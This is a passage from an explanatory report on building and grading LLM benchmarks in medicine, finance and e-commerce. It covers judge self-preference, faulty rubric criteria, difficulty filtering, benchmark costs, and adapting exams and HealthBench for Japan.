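Many judges are also among the models being tested. In MedQADE, five of the nine judges had written some of the answers. Four of the five accepted their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own answers 4 points less often. Judges also tended to favour other models from their own family.

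Some of that gap may be ordinary leniency, because a judge that accepts too many answers from every model will also accept too many of its own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) correct for this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They measure how often a judge passes a criterion that an answer failed, then divide the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

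On coding tasks, where a program can check whether an answer is correct, GPT-5 graded answers correctly 97% of the time. But it wrongly passed its own failed answers about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. Clear criteria therefore don't remove a model's bias toward its own answers. A model that misinterpreted a task when writing an answer may well misinterpret it again when grading.

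For HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues had no grades known to be correct, so they compared against the majority vote of five judges. By this measure, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points, while both Llama models graded their own answers more harshly than other models' answers. The bias was stronger for criteria with negative points and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals than for accuracy.

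In OpenAI's comparison with doctors on HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 graded both its own answers and the doctors', and its own scored 4.4 points higher. A bias of the size that Pombal and colleagues found could account for that lead, though probably not for GPT-6 Astra's 21-point lead.

### Faulty criteria

A perfect judge would still give wrong scores if the rubric contained mistakes. While adapting HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues' physicians flagged 67 items, and roughly a third of the problems were already in the original. Four kinds stand out:

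| Problem | Example from HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Reversed sign | −8 points for telling a caller to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions and stay on the line |
| Contradiction | +7 for suggesting that a patient skip or split a dose of an antidepressant, and −10 for suggesting it without first referring her to her psychiatrist |
| Unfinished text | −7 if the answer "Uses heavily technical terms like." |
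| Double counting | +9 for advising a patient with lasting leg cramps to see a doctor, and −9 for not doing so |

A reversed sign does the most damage. Suppose the other criteria in the emergency rubric are worth 40 points, and an answer that gives the advice about the dispatcher earns 30 of them. The faulty rubric subtracts 8 points for that advice, so the answer scores (30 − 8)/40, or 55%. With the sign corrected, it scores (30 + 8)/48, or 79%. Most good answers to this question would lose points in the same way, so the mistake could go unnoticed in a ranking.

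The contradiction probably arose because several physicians' criteria ended up in one rubric without anyone reconciling them. Both views may be defensible, but an answer can't satisfy both.

About 2% of the criteria Hisada and colleagues reviewed had a problem of this kind that came from the original. The 79 conversations were not a random sample, so the rate for all of HealthBench could be higher or lower. At 2%, such mistakes would rarely change which model leads, but they can badly distort the score for a single conversation. They also partly support OpenAI's view that HealthBench has a ceiling above which higher scores mean little.

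### Errors that no criterion covers

Rubrics can also miss a dangerous statement because nobody thought to write a criterion about it. To test this, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took o3's replies to medical questions from HealthBench and two other benchmarks and had another model insert one error into each, leaving the rest nearly unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, invented studies and missed drug interactions. A judge then graded both versions of each reply against the benchmark's own rubric.

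Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of the HealthBench pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they said that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment. The rubrics often registered no difference, and a tie was the most common result on all three benchmarks. To summarise the results, Farrow and colleagues use

$$\text{AUROC} = \text{share of pairs won by the original} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{share of ties}$$

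A value of 1 means that the original reply always scores higher, and random grading would give 0.5. HealthBench reached 0.599, so the share of pairs in which the original scored higher was only about 20 percentage points larger than the share in which it scored lower. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, perhaps partly because it has about two criteria per question in this test, compared with 11 for HealthBench.

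Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics missed most often, although the clinicians agreed that they mattered. For example, if a criterion gives points for recommending paracetamol for a mild headache, an answer that recommends a hundred times the safe dose would still earn them. The rubrics were better at catching errors that their writers could foresee, such as telling someone with chest pain to wait. Criteria specific to the question also caught more errors than general ones such as "The response has no factually incorrect information", which leaves the judge to rely on its own knowledge.

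Planted errors may differ from those models make naturally, and nobody had verified that o3's original replies were correct. A ranking could also be right despite the missed errors if the models that make more such errors also do worse on the criteria. But a high rubric score can't show that an answer is safe to follow.

Leaving the judge to find problems unaided doesn't work well either. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, asked three models whether medical answers left out anything important. On 540 answers that clinicians had reviewed, every setup scored between 0.49 and 0.56, at best slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Results on HealthBench were somewhat better, up to 0.66, but there GPT-4.1 had supplied the verdicts that counted as correct.

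When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. In one answer about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician flagged a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model flagged missing information about medical conditions that make exercise unsafe. Raw agreement would count this as a match because both called the answer incomplete. The best of the three models was GPT-5 Mini, which is small and dated, so newer models may do better.

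### Several judges, repeated runs and expert checks

The most common remedy for self-preference is to use several judges. Vals AI uses a jury of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for Finance Agent v2. Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Choosing a judge from a family that isn't in the test is simpler, but this is hard when the test includes every major developer.

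More judges help less than one would expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.4 between judges, five judges are worth 1.9 independent ones, nine are worth 2.1, and no number would be worth more than 2.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine real judges from seven model families, which were worth 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes on questions about how sentences relate to each other. In MedQADE, the best panel of five judges reached a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

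*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares three inexpensive LLM judges with Jev, a model that works quite differently and returns only a probability for each permitted verdict. When Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched in about 50% of cases. Most of the material was essays and general chat, and some of the "errors" may reflect unwritten conventions that the human graders followed. Still, the overlap makes a unanimous verdict from several judges weaker evidence of a correct grade than it seems.

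An agent's work varies between attempts, but Wang and colleagues found that running each question three times reduced the resulting uncertainty in each model's average to less than 0.25 points. Grades of the same work also vary. When Hisada and colleagues had a judge grade the same replies twice against criteria whose wording had not changed, 7.3% of the verdicts flipped. Averaging several gradings removes much of this noise, but it can't correct a judge that is consistently too strict or a criterion with the wrong sign.

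Only people or outside sources can reveal an error that all the judges share. Farrow and colleagues tried a web search on 380 pairs of answers, each an original and a version with a planted error, that the rubric had scored equally. The search flagged the planted error in about 78% of the pairs. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and without an expert it is unclear how many of those were real errors. They also added a criterion for each type of error, which caught 91% of the invented evidence, but the judge often labeled real studies as fake too, especially recent ones.

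Experts can check a sample of verdicts at a reasonable cost. If a judge agrees with an expert on 90% of 200 randomly chosen verdicts, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more if many of the verdicts come from the same few answers. The sample should include verdicts on which all the judges agreed, since checking only their disagreements would miss the errors they share. The experts should also read some answers before seeing the rubric and note anything dangerous, because checking verdicts against the rubric can't reveal a criterion it lacks. A single expert's opinion isn't enough to decide whether the judge was wrong if one expert in four would have given a different verdict, as with Hisada and colleagues' physicians.

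## The labour of building a benchmark from scratch

Building a benchmark takes months, whereas experts can check a few hundred of a judge's verdicts in days. Most of the cost is paying professionals with high hourly rates. The developers of four benchmarks from earlier sections have disclosed how many people they needed. The HealthBench figure comes from HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), and the HealthBench Professional figures come from OpenMFM's summary for clinicians, *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

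| Benchmark | Contributors | Finished items | Time or selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShoppingComp | 35 experts, 15 annotators | 145 | Over 1,000 expert hours and 3,000 annotator hours |
| BigFinanceBench | 52 authors, 12 reviewers | 928 | September 2025 to March 2026 |
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | 5,000 | – |
| HealthBench Professional | 190 physicians | 525 | 15,079 candidates |

Building ShoppingComp took about 28 hours of work per item. Experts spent 7 of those hours writing questions and settling disagreements, while annotators spent the other 21 checking products and collecting evidence. The total presumably includes work on questions that Tou and colleagues later dropped.

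### Planning the tasks and finding experts

The first step is to list the field's common tasks and decide how many items each should get. Without such a plan, item writers tend to write about what they know best, and the overall score depends on an accidental mix of tasks.

*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) describes how experts from banks, hedge funds and startups helped sort analysts' work into nine categories for Vals AI's first Finance Agent benchmark. The three easiest categories still contained 282 of the 537 questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led o3 by 52.0% to 51.4% when every question counted equally, but o3 led by 46.8% to 45.9% when every category counted equally. Both gaps are within the margin of error, but the reversal shows that the mix of tasks can decide a close ranking.

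*FinFIRST* (2026), a test of agents that search for financial information, adjusted its mix of questions while they were being written. The organisers compared the questions from more than 50 finance professionals with a target distribution, asked writers to fill the gaps, and revised or removed questions in categories that had too many.

The next step is to recruit people who can write such questions. Wang and colleagues found question writers for BigFinanceBench through a staffing firm and through contacts in banking, private equity and business schools. Some projects also test candidates rather than relying on their CVs. Candidates for *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 professional tasks, had to pass an exam in their field and then complete a trial task, which a senior annotator reviewed. The vendors that supplied experts for the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) also tested whether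 candidates could write clear questions and answers, a skill that an excellent accountant or doctor may lack.

This screening is worth paying for because a wrong reference answer penalises every model that gets the question right.

### Writing questions, answers and rubrics

Experts in the field write the questions, usually from their own experience. In BigFinanceBench, the difficulty had to come from the need for specialist judgment. For example, a question about Ford's value could require the agent to separate out Ford Credit, the company's lending business. Reviewers rejected questions that asked for the same simple figure from many companies, since a model could fail those through one careless slip.

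The author then works out the reference answer and rounds only the final figure. If the method allows small differences in intermediate values, the author sets a margin and checks that every value within it still leads to the correct final answer.

Rubrics take a lot of work to write, even though each criterion is short. For a five-year growth rate, the author has to write one criterion for each input, one for the formula and one for the result. Each criterion must also make sense on its own. "Uses the above calculation correctly" is not allowed, because a judge who sees only that line can't tell which calculation it refers to. BigFinanceBench has 15,656 criteria, or about 300 per author.

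An LLM can do some of the drafting. Bigeard and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the experts' answers into rubrics, then reviewed each one by hand. One answer said that the used-car seller Carvana had raised its gross profit per vehicle from $2,852 in 2019 to $7,196 in 2024, and gave two reasons. It became five checks: one for each figure, one for the yearly growth rate and one for each reason. A sixth check was whether anything in the tested model's answer contradicted the expert's.

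### Independent review

Authors are bad at finding their own mistakes, so a second expert has to check each item. BigFinanceBench's reviewers redid the calculation themselves, then checked the rubric line by line. The author and reviewer exchanged comments until they agreed.

The records contain substantive comments or edits for 748 of the 928 items (81%). The true share is probably higher, because authors and reviewers often replaced a long exchange with a final "looks good". An expert's first draft was therefore rarely ready to use, but 81% is not an error rate, since many edits may have concerned wording or point weights.

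Review doesn't catch every error. Both BigFinanceBench items from earlier sections passed review, but the Dayforce question refers to "last year" without a date, and the weights in the Udemy rubric don't add up to the stated total. Workload may be part of the reason, since one reviewer checked more than a quarter of all the items.

Medical items can need even more people. At least three physicians worked on each finished item in HealthBench Professional. One wrote the conversation and the rubric, another reviewed them for realism, difficulty and quality, and a final review settled open questions.

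### Difficulty filtering

*Difficulty filtering* means keeping only the items that current models fail. Some developers apply it loosely and drop only the items that most models can already answer. The main reason for filtering, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), is that an item separates the best models most clearly when its difficulty is close to their ability. A question that every model answers correctly adds nothing to the ranking but still costs money to run and grade.

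The filters differ in strictness. A BigFinanceBench question qualified only if Rogo's own agent and at least one other leading system (Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini) failed it. Tou and colleagues dropped questions that most of the tested agents had solved, along with near-duplicates and questions with more than ten suitable products.

Filtering discards work that someone has already done. OpenAI kept only 3.5% of the candidates for HealthBench Professional. The physicians selected for realism and quality as well as difficulty, so the rejected candidates weren't necessarily too easy. Many candidates also took little extra work to collect because they came from doctors' ordinary use of ChatGPT. In finance, where an expert may spend hours on a draft, discarding such a large share would be too expensive.

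The filter also lowers scores by construction. If a developer keeps a share $k$ of the original questions, a model's accuracy on all of them is

$$A = (1-k)\,A_{\text{dropped}} + k\,A_{\text{kept}}$$

For *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, the developers kept 1,696 of 2,665 questions, or 64%, based on how a group of models had answered them. A model outside that group scored 72.0% on the full set and 59.0% on the kept questions. Filtering therefore lowered its score by 13 points without any change in the model, which must have answered about 95% of the dropped questions correctly.

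A stricter filter has a larger effect. Suppose a developer keeps one draft question in five, and a model gets 40% of the kept questions and 95% of the dropped ones right. The published score is 40%, but the model got 84% of all the drafts right. Readers can calculate the second figure only if the developer also publishes how many questions it dropped and how the model did on them. Even that figure would not show how often the model succeeds in ordinary work, because question writers usually try to write hard questions.

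In HealthBench Professional, filtering the cases changed the scores much more than it changed ChatGPT for Clinicians' lead over doctors. According to OpenMFM, the product scored 59.0 on the whole benchmark and 69.0 on typical cases from ordinary use, while the doctors scored 43.7 and 55.7. The selected cases were therefore harder for the doctors too, and the product led by about 15 points on the whole benchmark and 13 on the typical cases.

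### Models that vote on the questions

Filtering can also put particular models at a disadvantage. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, explains this with a panel of four models. A question stays in the benchmark if fewer than half of them, so at most one, answer it correctly. If exactly one of the other three models gets a question right, model A's answer decides:

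| Model A's answer | Correct answers in the panel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1 of 4 | The question stays and counts against A |
| Right | 2 of 4 | The developer drops it, so A gets no credit |

A's own vote can therefore never raise its score on the kept questions, while a model outside the panel doesn't have this disadvantage. If the panel had only one model and the developer reused its answers for the final score, that model would score zero.

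The penalty from filtering is smaller because models attempt the questions again in the actual test. A model that solves a question half the time may fail it during filtering and then get it right in the test. This helps to explain how models from the same families that BigFinanceBench used for filtering could still get over 40% of the final answers right.

Filtering seems to have a modest effect on rankings, at least in the general benchmarks that researchers have studied. In Li's study of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, filtering changed the order mainly among models that scored close to random guessing and among descendants of Llama 2, which held half of the panel's votes. In OpenTWBench, models without a vote also lost 8 to 16 points, so being on the panel did not cause most of the drop.

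BigFinanceBench's filter could have a stronger effect, because only two systems had to fail each question, and one was always Rogo's agent. The authors could choose the other system, so the penalty was spread over several developers. HealthBench Professional's physicians rated difficulty using OpenAI's models, so a competitor's model with different weaknesses may have had an easier test.

Filtering also complicates comparisons over time. If a newer model raises the top score from 45% to 65%, some of the gain may come from questions that were hard only for the older models. A developer could measure this by setting aside a random sample of the draft questions before filtering and scoring it separately. The hard questions would then be used to rank the models, and the random sample would better indicate how often the models fail.

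### Building the test environment

Engineers also have to build a harness, and some tasks need a sandbox with invented documents. For *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Benchek, Bennett and colleagues created ten fictional companies, each frozen at the end of a month. The 16 tasks for a typical company together draw on 73 different files.

The team wrote a profile of each company, then specified every file and task. They kept a register of every deliberate contradiction between documents, because an accidental one could make a correct answer look wrong. They also wrote a style guide for each company so that its files would look as if they came from the same place. LLMs or other software can produce much of the text, but on average 14 experts still worked on each company.

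Finance Agent avoids most of this labour by using real company filings. Its engineers still had to separate a model's mistakes from technical failures, so that models would not lose points for the latter. If a search service is overloaded and refuses a request, the harness tries again up to eight times. If the model enters an invalid search, the harness returns an error message and the model has to correct the search.

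### Checking the judge and measuring people

Validating the LLM judge also takes expert time. Benchek and colleagues had three experts each grade 1,687 criteria, which produced 5,061 verdicts in total. They then tested ten judge setups against the majority verdicts. DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with 97.1% of the majority verdicts and did as well as the best proprietary judge, Claude Opus 4.8.

The choice of judge matters financially because the main test of nine models produced 11,520 runs, which required roughly 157,000 verdicts at about 14 criteria per task. A few thousand expert verdicts can therefore save more than they cost if they show that a cheaper judge is good enough.

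A human baseline requires people who didn't write the questions. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI gave each task to a doctor in a suitable specialty, because comparing the models with doctors working outside their specialties would have made the models look better than they are.

Some developers measure only people's time. Experts took an average of 16.8 minutes to answer each Finance Agent question, and Bigeard and colleagues valued that time at $25.66, or about $91 an hour. At that rate, answering all 537 questions once would cost about $13,800. Their results table gives the cost of the experts' answers but not their accuracy. The 16.8 minutes also excludes writing and reviewing each question, which usually takes much longer than answering it.

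### What contributors earn

Benchmark developers rarely disclose what they paid contributors. Wang and colleagues mention only "competitive professional hourly rates". Brand and Burnham could not find out what contributors earned for APEX-Agents or GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. They report that freelancers received an average of $41 for each old project they supplied to the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance work. The price was so low because clients had already paid for the work, at an average of $600 per project.

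Experts who revised and evaluated questions for *KoBLEX* (2025), a Korean legal benchmark, received about $75 for an estimated 2.5 hours of work, or $30 an hour. That was roughly four times South Korea's minimum wage but a third of the rate in Bigeard and colleagues' calculation.

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimate the cost of reviewing GDPval's 1,320 tasks. For each occupation, they calculate

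$$\text{cost} = 30 \text{ tasks} \times 5 \text{ reviews} \times \frac{109}{60} \text{ hours} \times \text{hourly wage}$$

The estimated total cost for all 44 occupations is $566,296, or about $429 per task. The 109 minutes are the time people took to review a model's output, which may differ from the time needed to review a new task. Wan and colleagues have low to medium confidence in the estimate and consider it a probable lower bound because it leaves out drafting and editing.

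### A budget for 500 items

The following hypothetical budget covers 500 finance questions, each of which an expert can answer in about an hour using public documents. It assumes that everyone earns $90 an hour and that the filter removes a third of the drafts before anyone writes rubrics for them.

| Step | Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping the tasks | 5 experts, 20 hours each | 100 | $9,000 |
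| Recruiting and training | 40 experts, 4 paid hours each | 160 | $14,400 |
| Questions and reference answers | 750 drafts, 2 hours each | 1,500 | $135,000 |
| Difficulty filtering | 750 drafts, 2 models, $2 per attempt | – | $3,000 |
| Rubrics | 500 items, 1 hour each | 500 | $45,000 |
| Review and corrections | 500 items, 1.5 hours each | 750 | $67,500 |
| Harness | 1 engineer for 10 weeks | 400 | $36,000 |
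| Judge validation | 5,100 verdicts, 2 minutes each | 170 | $15,300 |
| Human baseline | 200 items, 1 hour each | 200 | $18,000 |
| Total | | 3,780 | $343,200 |

This comes to $686 per item, excluding agency fees, project management and a sandbox. Labour costs far more than model fees, so developers look for cheaper methods. *FinInteract* (2026), for example, uses an LLM to write finance questions at $0.31 each in fees, before human checks.

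The filter strongly affects the total cost. The 250 dropped drafts cost $45,000 in labour, and finishing their rubrics and reviews before testing the questions would waste another $56,250. If the filter removed two thirds of the drafts instead of one third, the authors would have to write 1,500 drafts, and the total would rise to about $481,000.

Published figures suggest that the budget is somewhat low. If each item took as much labour as in ShoppingComp, 500 items would take about 3,450 expert hours and 10,300 annotator hours. At $90 an hour for experts and $30 for annotators, that would cost about $620,000. The budget allows only $135 per item for review, less than a third of the GDPval estimate. But GDPval's tasks take professionals about seven hours each, so they contain more to check.

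### The cost of testing each model

Nearly all of the $343,200 is a one-off cost. Each test of a model adds a further cost, which depends on how long the model runs and what its developer charges.

Running Finance Agent in 2025 cost an average of $3.79 per question with o3, $0.23 with GPT-4.1 and less than one cent with Llama 4 Maverick. One pass through all 537 questions cost about $2,030, $124 and $1.24, respectively. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest of the three, averaged only 3.1% accuracy across the question categories.

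Current models can still be expensive to test. Claude Fable 5.2 led Finance Agent v2.1 in November 2026 at $4.83 per question. Vals AI runs every model three times, so testing one model at that price on the hypothetical 500 items would cost $7,245, assuming the published figure covers one run. That is only about 2% of the cost of building the benchmark, but testing 48 such models would cost more than building it.

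Costs are similar for other long research tasks. *DRBench Pro* (2026) lists model fees for writing 144 research reports, not including the cost of grading them. The fees range from $29.80 with Qwen Deep Research to $306.75 with o3 Deep Research, with Claude Opus 5 at $260.79.

Developers can limit how much an agent spends on each task, but the limit may affect the score. Benchek and colleagues tried budgets from $1 to $50 per accounting task. Three attempts at all 160 tasks could therefore cost up to $480 per model at the lowest limit and $24,000 at the highest. The larger budgets helped only models that would otherwise have reached the limit before finishing.

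Developers may have to pay for evaluation again when they change a benchmark. If they change the harness, they have to rerun every model that should stay on the leaderboard. Changing the judge costs less if they saved the models' old answers, because they only have to repeat the grading.

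## Reusing exams, drafts and existing benchmarks in a new field or country

A team testing models on Japanese tax or German medicine can reuse parts of an existing benchmark, but the parts that transfer most easily are the cheaper ones to build. In the hypothetical budget for 500 finance questions, the harness took 400 of the 3,780 hours, so a team that already had one would save only about a tenth of the labour.

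Harnesses transfer well. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026), a benchmark made from Japanese finance exams, ran part of its tests in harnesses that others built for software tasks. Scoring methods also transfer. For their Japanese version of HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues kept the scoring formula and translated the judge's instructions line by line, though they still needed physicians' verdicts to find out which judge worked in Japanese.

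A team building a Japanese version of BigFinanceBench could keep the step limit, the calculator and the rubric formula, and replace the search of EDGAR with a search of EDINET, Japan's database of company filings. It would have to redo most of the rest. Experts in Japanese accounting would need to work out new reference answers, because a question like the one about Dayforce depends on US rules for software costs. Even "third quarter" usually means October to December in Japan, where most companies' financial year starts in April. Developers who can't afford this work look for questions and answers that already exist or that a program can produce.

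### Converting professional exams

Exam boards have already paid experts to write questions. JFinBench takes 321 items from the 2026 editions of six Japanese exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. Sugiura and colleagues chose exams with questions published as PDF files and publicly available answer keys. They convert each exam in three steps:

1. Shared scripts turn every page into an image, and Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribes it. A program compares the result with the text stored in the PDF to find missing or invented characters.
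2. A coding agent, Claude Code, writes a separate program for each exam. This program splits the transcript into items, attaches the options and answers, and cuts out the diagrams.
3. A person compares every finished item with the original page and describes any problems in ordinary language. The agent then corrects its program and produces the item again.

The human check caught some basic mistakes. Early versions treated conditions in a question as answer options, left "continued on the next page" in the text and cut off parts of diagrams. Checking took about two hours per exam, or 12 hours in total, just over two minutes per item. This doesn't include the time spent writing the shared scripts and instructing the agent.

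The check is quick because it only looks for copying errors. One author, a native Japanese speaker, did all of it and didn't have to solve the questions again. An error in an answer key would therefore stay in the benchmark. The keys for the tax exam and one of the two bookkeeping exams, 64 items in all, come from a private preparatory school, not the exam organisers.

Without tools, the best models came close to full marks on most of the exams as soon as the benchmark appeared:

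| Exam | Items | Answer format | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public accountant, first stage | 93 | Multiple choice | 97.1% | 84.2% |
| Tax accountant | 40 | Forms and essays | 79.4% | 48.1% |
| Financial planner | 65 | Multiple choice, short answers | 100.0% | 87.7% |
| Bank counter services | 66 | Multiple choice, short answers | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Nissho bookkeeping | 24 | Short answers, one form | 100.0% | 96.8% |
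| Zensho bookkeeping | 33 | Short answers | 98.0% | 92.9% |
| Average of the six exams | 321 | | 95.8% | 83.4% |

GPT-6 Astra averaged 93.6% without tools and 97.3% with a terminal and web access. The benchmark still separates weaker models, the lowest of which averaged 50.9%, so it could help a Japanese bank choose among cheap models it can run on its own computers. It is little help in deciding which of the leading two is better.

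The tax exam is harder partly because it requires long calculations and essays. Models often described the purpose of a law correctly but couldn't list its exact requirements from memory. An essay's score is the share of the answer key's main points that it covers, so models may also lose points because of what the preparatory school chose to include in the key. A developer who wants more difficult items could convert only exams like this, but there are fewer of them and they are harder to grade.

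Official exams also have legal and practical limits. Sugiura and colleagues aren't allowed to redistribute the two bookkeeping exams, so users have to download the PDFs and rebuild those 57 items themselves. The benchmark omits the securities analyst exam because its past questions aren't available as official PDFs. Answers to the included exams are online, so an agent with web access can look them up. An audit of 11,556 attempts in one harness found eight that had used published answers, and these scored zero.

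The same method should work for medical licensing exams, but not for online shopping, which has no comparable exam. In any field, it misses situations that exams leave out, such as a client forgetting to mention a debt.

### Adapting a benchmark to another country

*Localisation* means adapting a benchmark's content and grading to another country's rules and practice, not just translating it. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) proposes labelling every dataset by how it was made, with separate labels for machine translation, machine translation with human revision, human translation and full localisation.

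One task in *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026), a multilingual test of agents, asks about returning bottles during a road trip. The Korean translation kept the American highways and units, while the localised version uses Korean routes, metric units and a Korean reward scheme for recycling. An agent given the plain translation can turn it back into English and solve the American task, which would be weak evidence of how well it serves people in Korea.

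In medicine, the grading has to change too. One HealthBench case concerns a cough syrup sold in Italy. If a translator adapts the case for Japan by replacing only the product's name, the rubric penalises a correct statement about the Japanese syrup's ingredients. Emergency numbers, blood pressure guidelines, insurance rules and available drugs also differ between countries.

Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan to create JHealthBench-L. GPT-5.5 translated the cases, then searched Japanese sources and proposed a local version of every message and criterion, with citations. A specialist compared the original, the translation and the local draft, and could adopt either Japanese version, rewrite the text or delete it. Two other physicians reviewed the result without knowing who or what had written each line, and a group that included physicians settled the remaining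 problems.

The specialists made these choices for the 1,030 original criteria:

| Choice | Criteria | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the LLM's proposal | 831 | 80.7% |
| Keep the plain translation | 149 | 14.5% |
| Rewrite | 45 | 4.4% |
| Delete | 5 | 0.5% |

Specialists rewrote few criteria partly because accepting a draft is faster than improving it, and the plan allowed them 30 minutes per case, or about two minutes for each of roughly 13 criteria. However, the independent reviewers mostly agreed with the specialists. They asked for changes to 5.0% of the LLM proposals that specialists had adopted, compared with 14.1% of the translations that specialists had kept, so the LLM drafts seem to have been more useful than plain translation.

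In a few criteria, the model had inserted the name of a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the service in question, an error that only someone who knows the Japanese system would notice. Developers also can't save much time by reviewing only the cases that a model rates as difficult, because GPT-5.5's estimate of how much work a rubric needed matched the specialist's in only 33 of 79 cases. Two physicians agreed with each other only slightly more often, in 43 of 80.

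Hisada and colleagues conclude that LLMs can handle routine substitutions, but that changing weights and removing duplicate criteria takes a physician. Their experiment supports the conclusion about substitutions better than the one about physicians, because they told the model not to change points or to delete, merge or split criteria. It could only flag such problems, which it did in five cases. In four of them, a physician later changed or deleted the criterion.

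The physicians' work cost about 860,000 yen, or roughly 11,000 yen per case. The budget allowed one hour per case, with 30 minutes for the specialist and 15 for each reviewer, or about 80 hours in total. These planned hours exclude the authors' work on the guidelines and the final decisions, and the actual time may have been longer.

### What translation alone gets wrong

Hisada and colleagues tested 18 models on both the plain translation and the localised version to find out whether the physicians' work was necessary. The two rankings were similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.817, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. About 14 of the 153 pairs of models were in a different order. The average score was only 2.7 percentage points higher on the localised version.

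Verdicts on single criteria changed much more. In 44 cases, the conversation was the same in both versions, so a judge could grade identical replies against both rubrics. Its verdict changed for 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% from regrading noise alone.

Some of that difference comes from rewording and corrections rather than from Japanese medicine. Among criteria adapted to Japan, 25.5% of verdicts changed, but 10.7% also changed where the new version only reworded the translation. The modified criteria also include corrections of mistakes in the original HealthBench, such as points with the wrong sign.

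Models can keep the same ranking even when the grading is wrong. In one case, a user describes acute chest pain. A good answer in Japan tells them to call 119, but the translated rubric gives nine points for Brazilian emergency numbers because the original conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese. None of the 54 replies from the 18 models earned those points, while 48 earned them under the localised rubric. A reply by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the localised one. This criterion hardly affected the models' order because they had all lost the same nine points.

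A machine translation may therefore be good enough for a first comparison of models. A hospital that needs to know whether a model gives safe advice in Japan can't rely on the translation, because correct local advice is scored as a mistake. All 79 cases are questions from patients, so the rate of changed verdicts could differ for questions from clinicians.

Agent benchmarks need further changes because their sandboxes also contain foreign data. *J-tau* (2026) is a Japanese version of tau-bench, which tests customer service agents. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro translations of the company policies, tool descriptions, databases and customers' instructions, and replaces names, addresses and phone numbers with invented Japanese ones. Human reviewers checked the result.

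J-tau also corrects faults in the original benchmark's tasks and scoring. The earlier procedure inflated the scores of models prone to certain errors. J-tau counts a run as failed if the agent caused the error and discards it only if the simulated customer did. A team that copies a benchmark without checking it will also copy any faults like these.

### Generating tasks from product data

E-commerce, unlike medicine, has large databases in which a program can look up many of the correct answers, so developers can choose the answer first and then write the question.

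Du and colleagues did this for EComAgentBench, the test in which agents must find requirements in a request, a saved profile and the customer's replies. A program takes a product from the catalogue and sets the requirements, such as the colour black and a rating of at least 3.5 stars. It also sets where the agent can find each one. An LLM then writes the request, the profile and the replies. It may phrase a requirement badly, but it can't change what counts as correct.

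Automatic checks rejected 259 of the 921 generated tasks:

| Main reason for rejection | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The request left out a requirement | 80 |
| The rubric and the catalogue didn't match | 79 |
| The text revealed hidden information | 49 |
| A requirement to exclude something was invalid | 42 |
| The task was unnatural, contradictory or had another fault | 9 |

Discarding 28% of the tasks would be expensive if experts had written them, but here it wastes little more than computing time. The checks are worse at catching requests that no customer would make, such as the one for a charger with the "2-COIN" operating system, because such requests still match the catalogue.

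ComboShoppingBench, which tests agents on baskets and coupons, also starts from an answer, in this case a valid basket. Li and colleagues wrote 16 general briefs and 291 shopping goals, such as setting up a new phone, and reviewed every pairing of a goal and a brief by hand before an agent looked for the baskets. The budget is a range around $p$, the lowest price of the basket with the task's coupons:

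$$L = s\left\lfloor \frac{p-\delta}{s} \right\rfloor, \qquad U = s\left\lceil \frac{p+\delta}{s} \right\rceil, \qquad \delta = \max(0.15\,p,\ 5)$$

$L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper limits in yuan, and $s$ is a rounding step that depends on the price. The brackets round $L$ down and $U$ up. For a basket that costs 298.14 yuan, $s$ is 10 and $\delta$ is 44.72, so the range for a budget of "around 300 yuan" is 250 to 350 yuan. The original basket's price always falls within the range.

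This guarantee prevents impossible tasks, but it also excludes cases where no product meets a customer's wishes. Real shops face such cases every day, and a good assistant tells the customer that nothing fits. Neither benchmark penalizes an agent for always recommending something.

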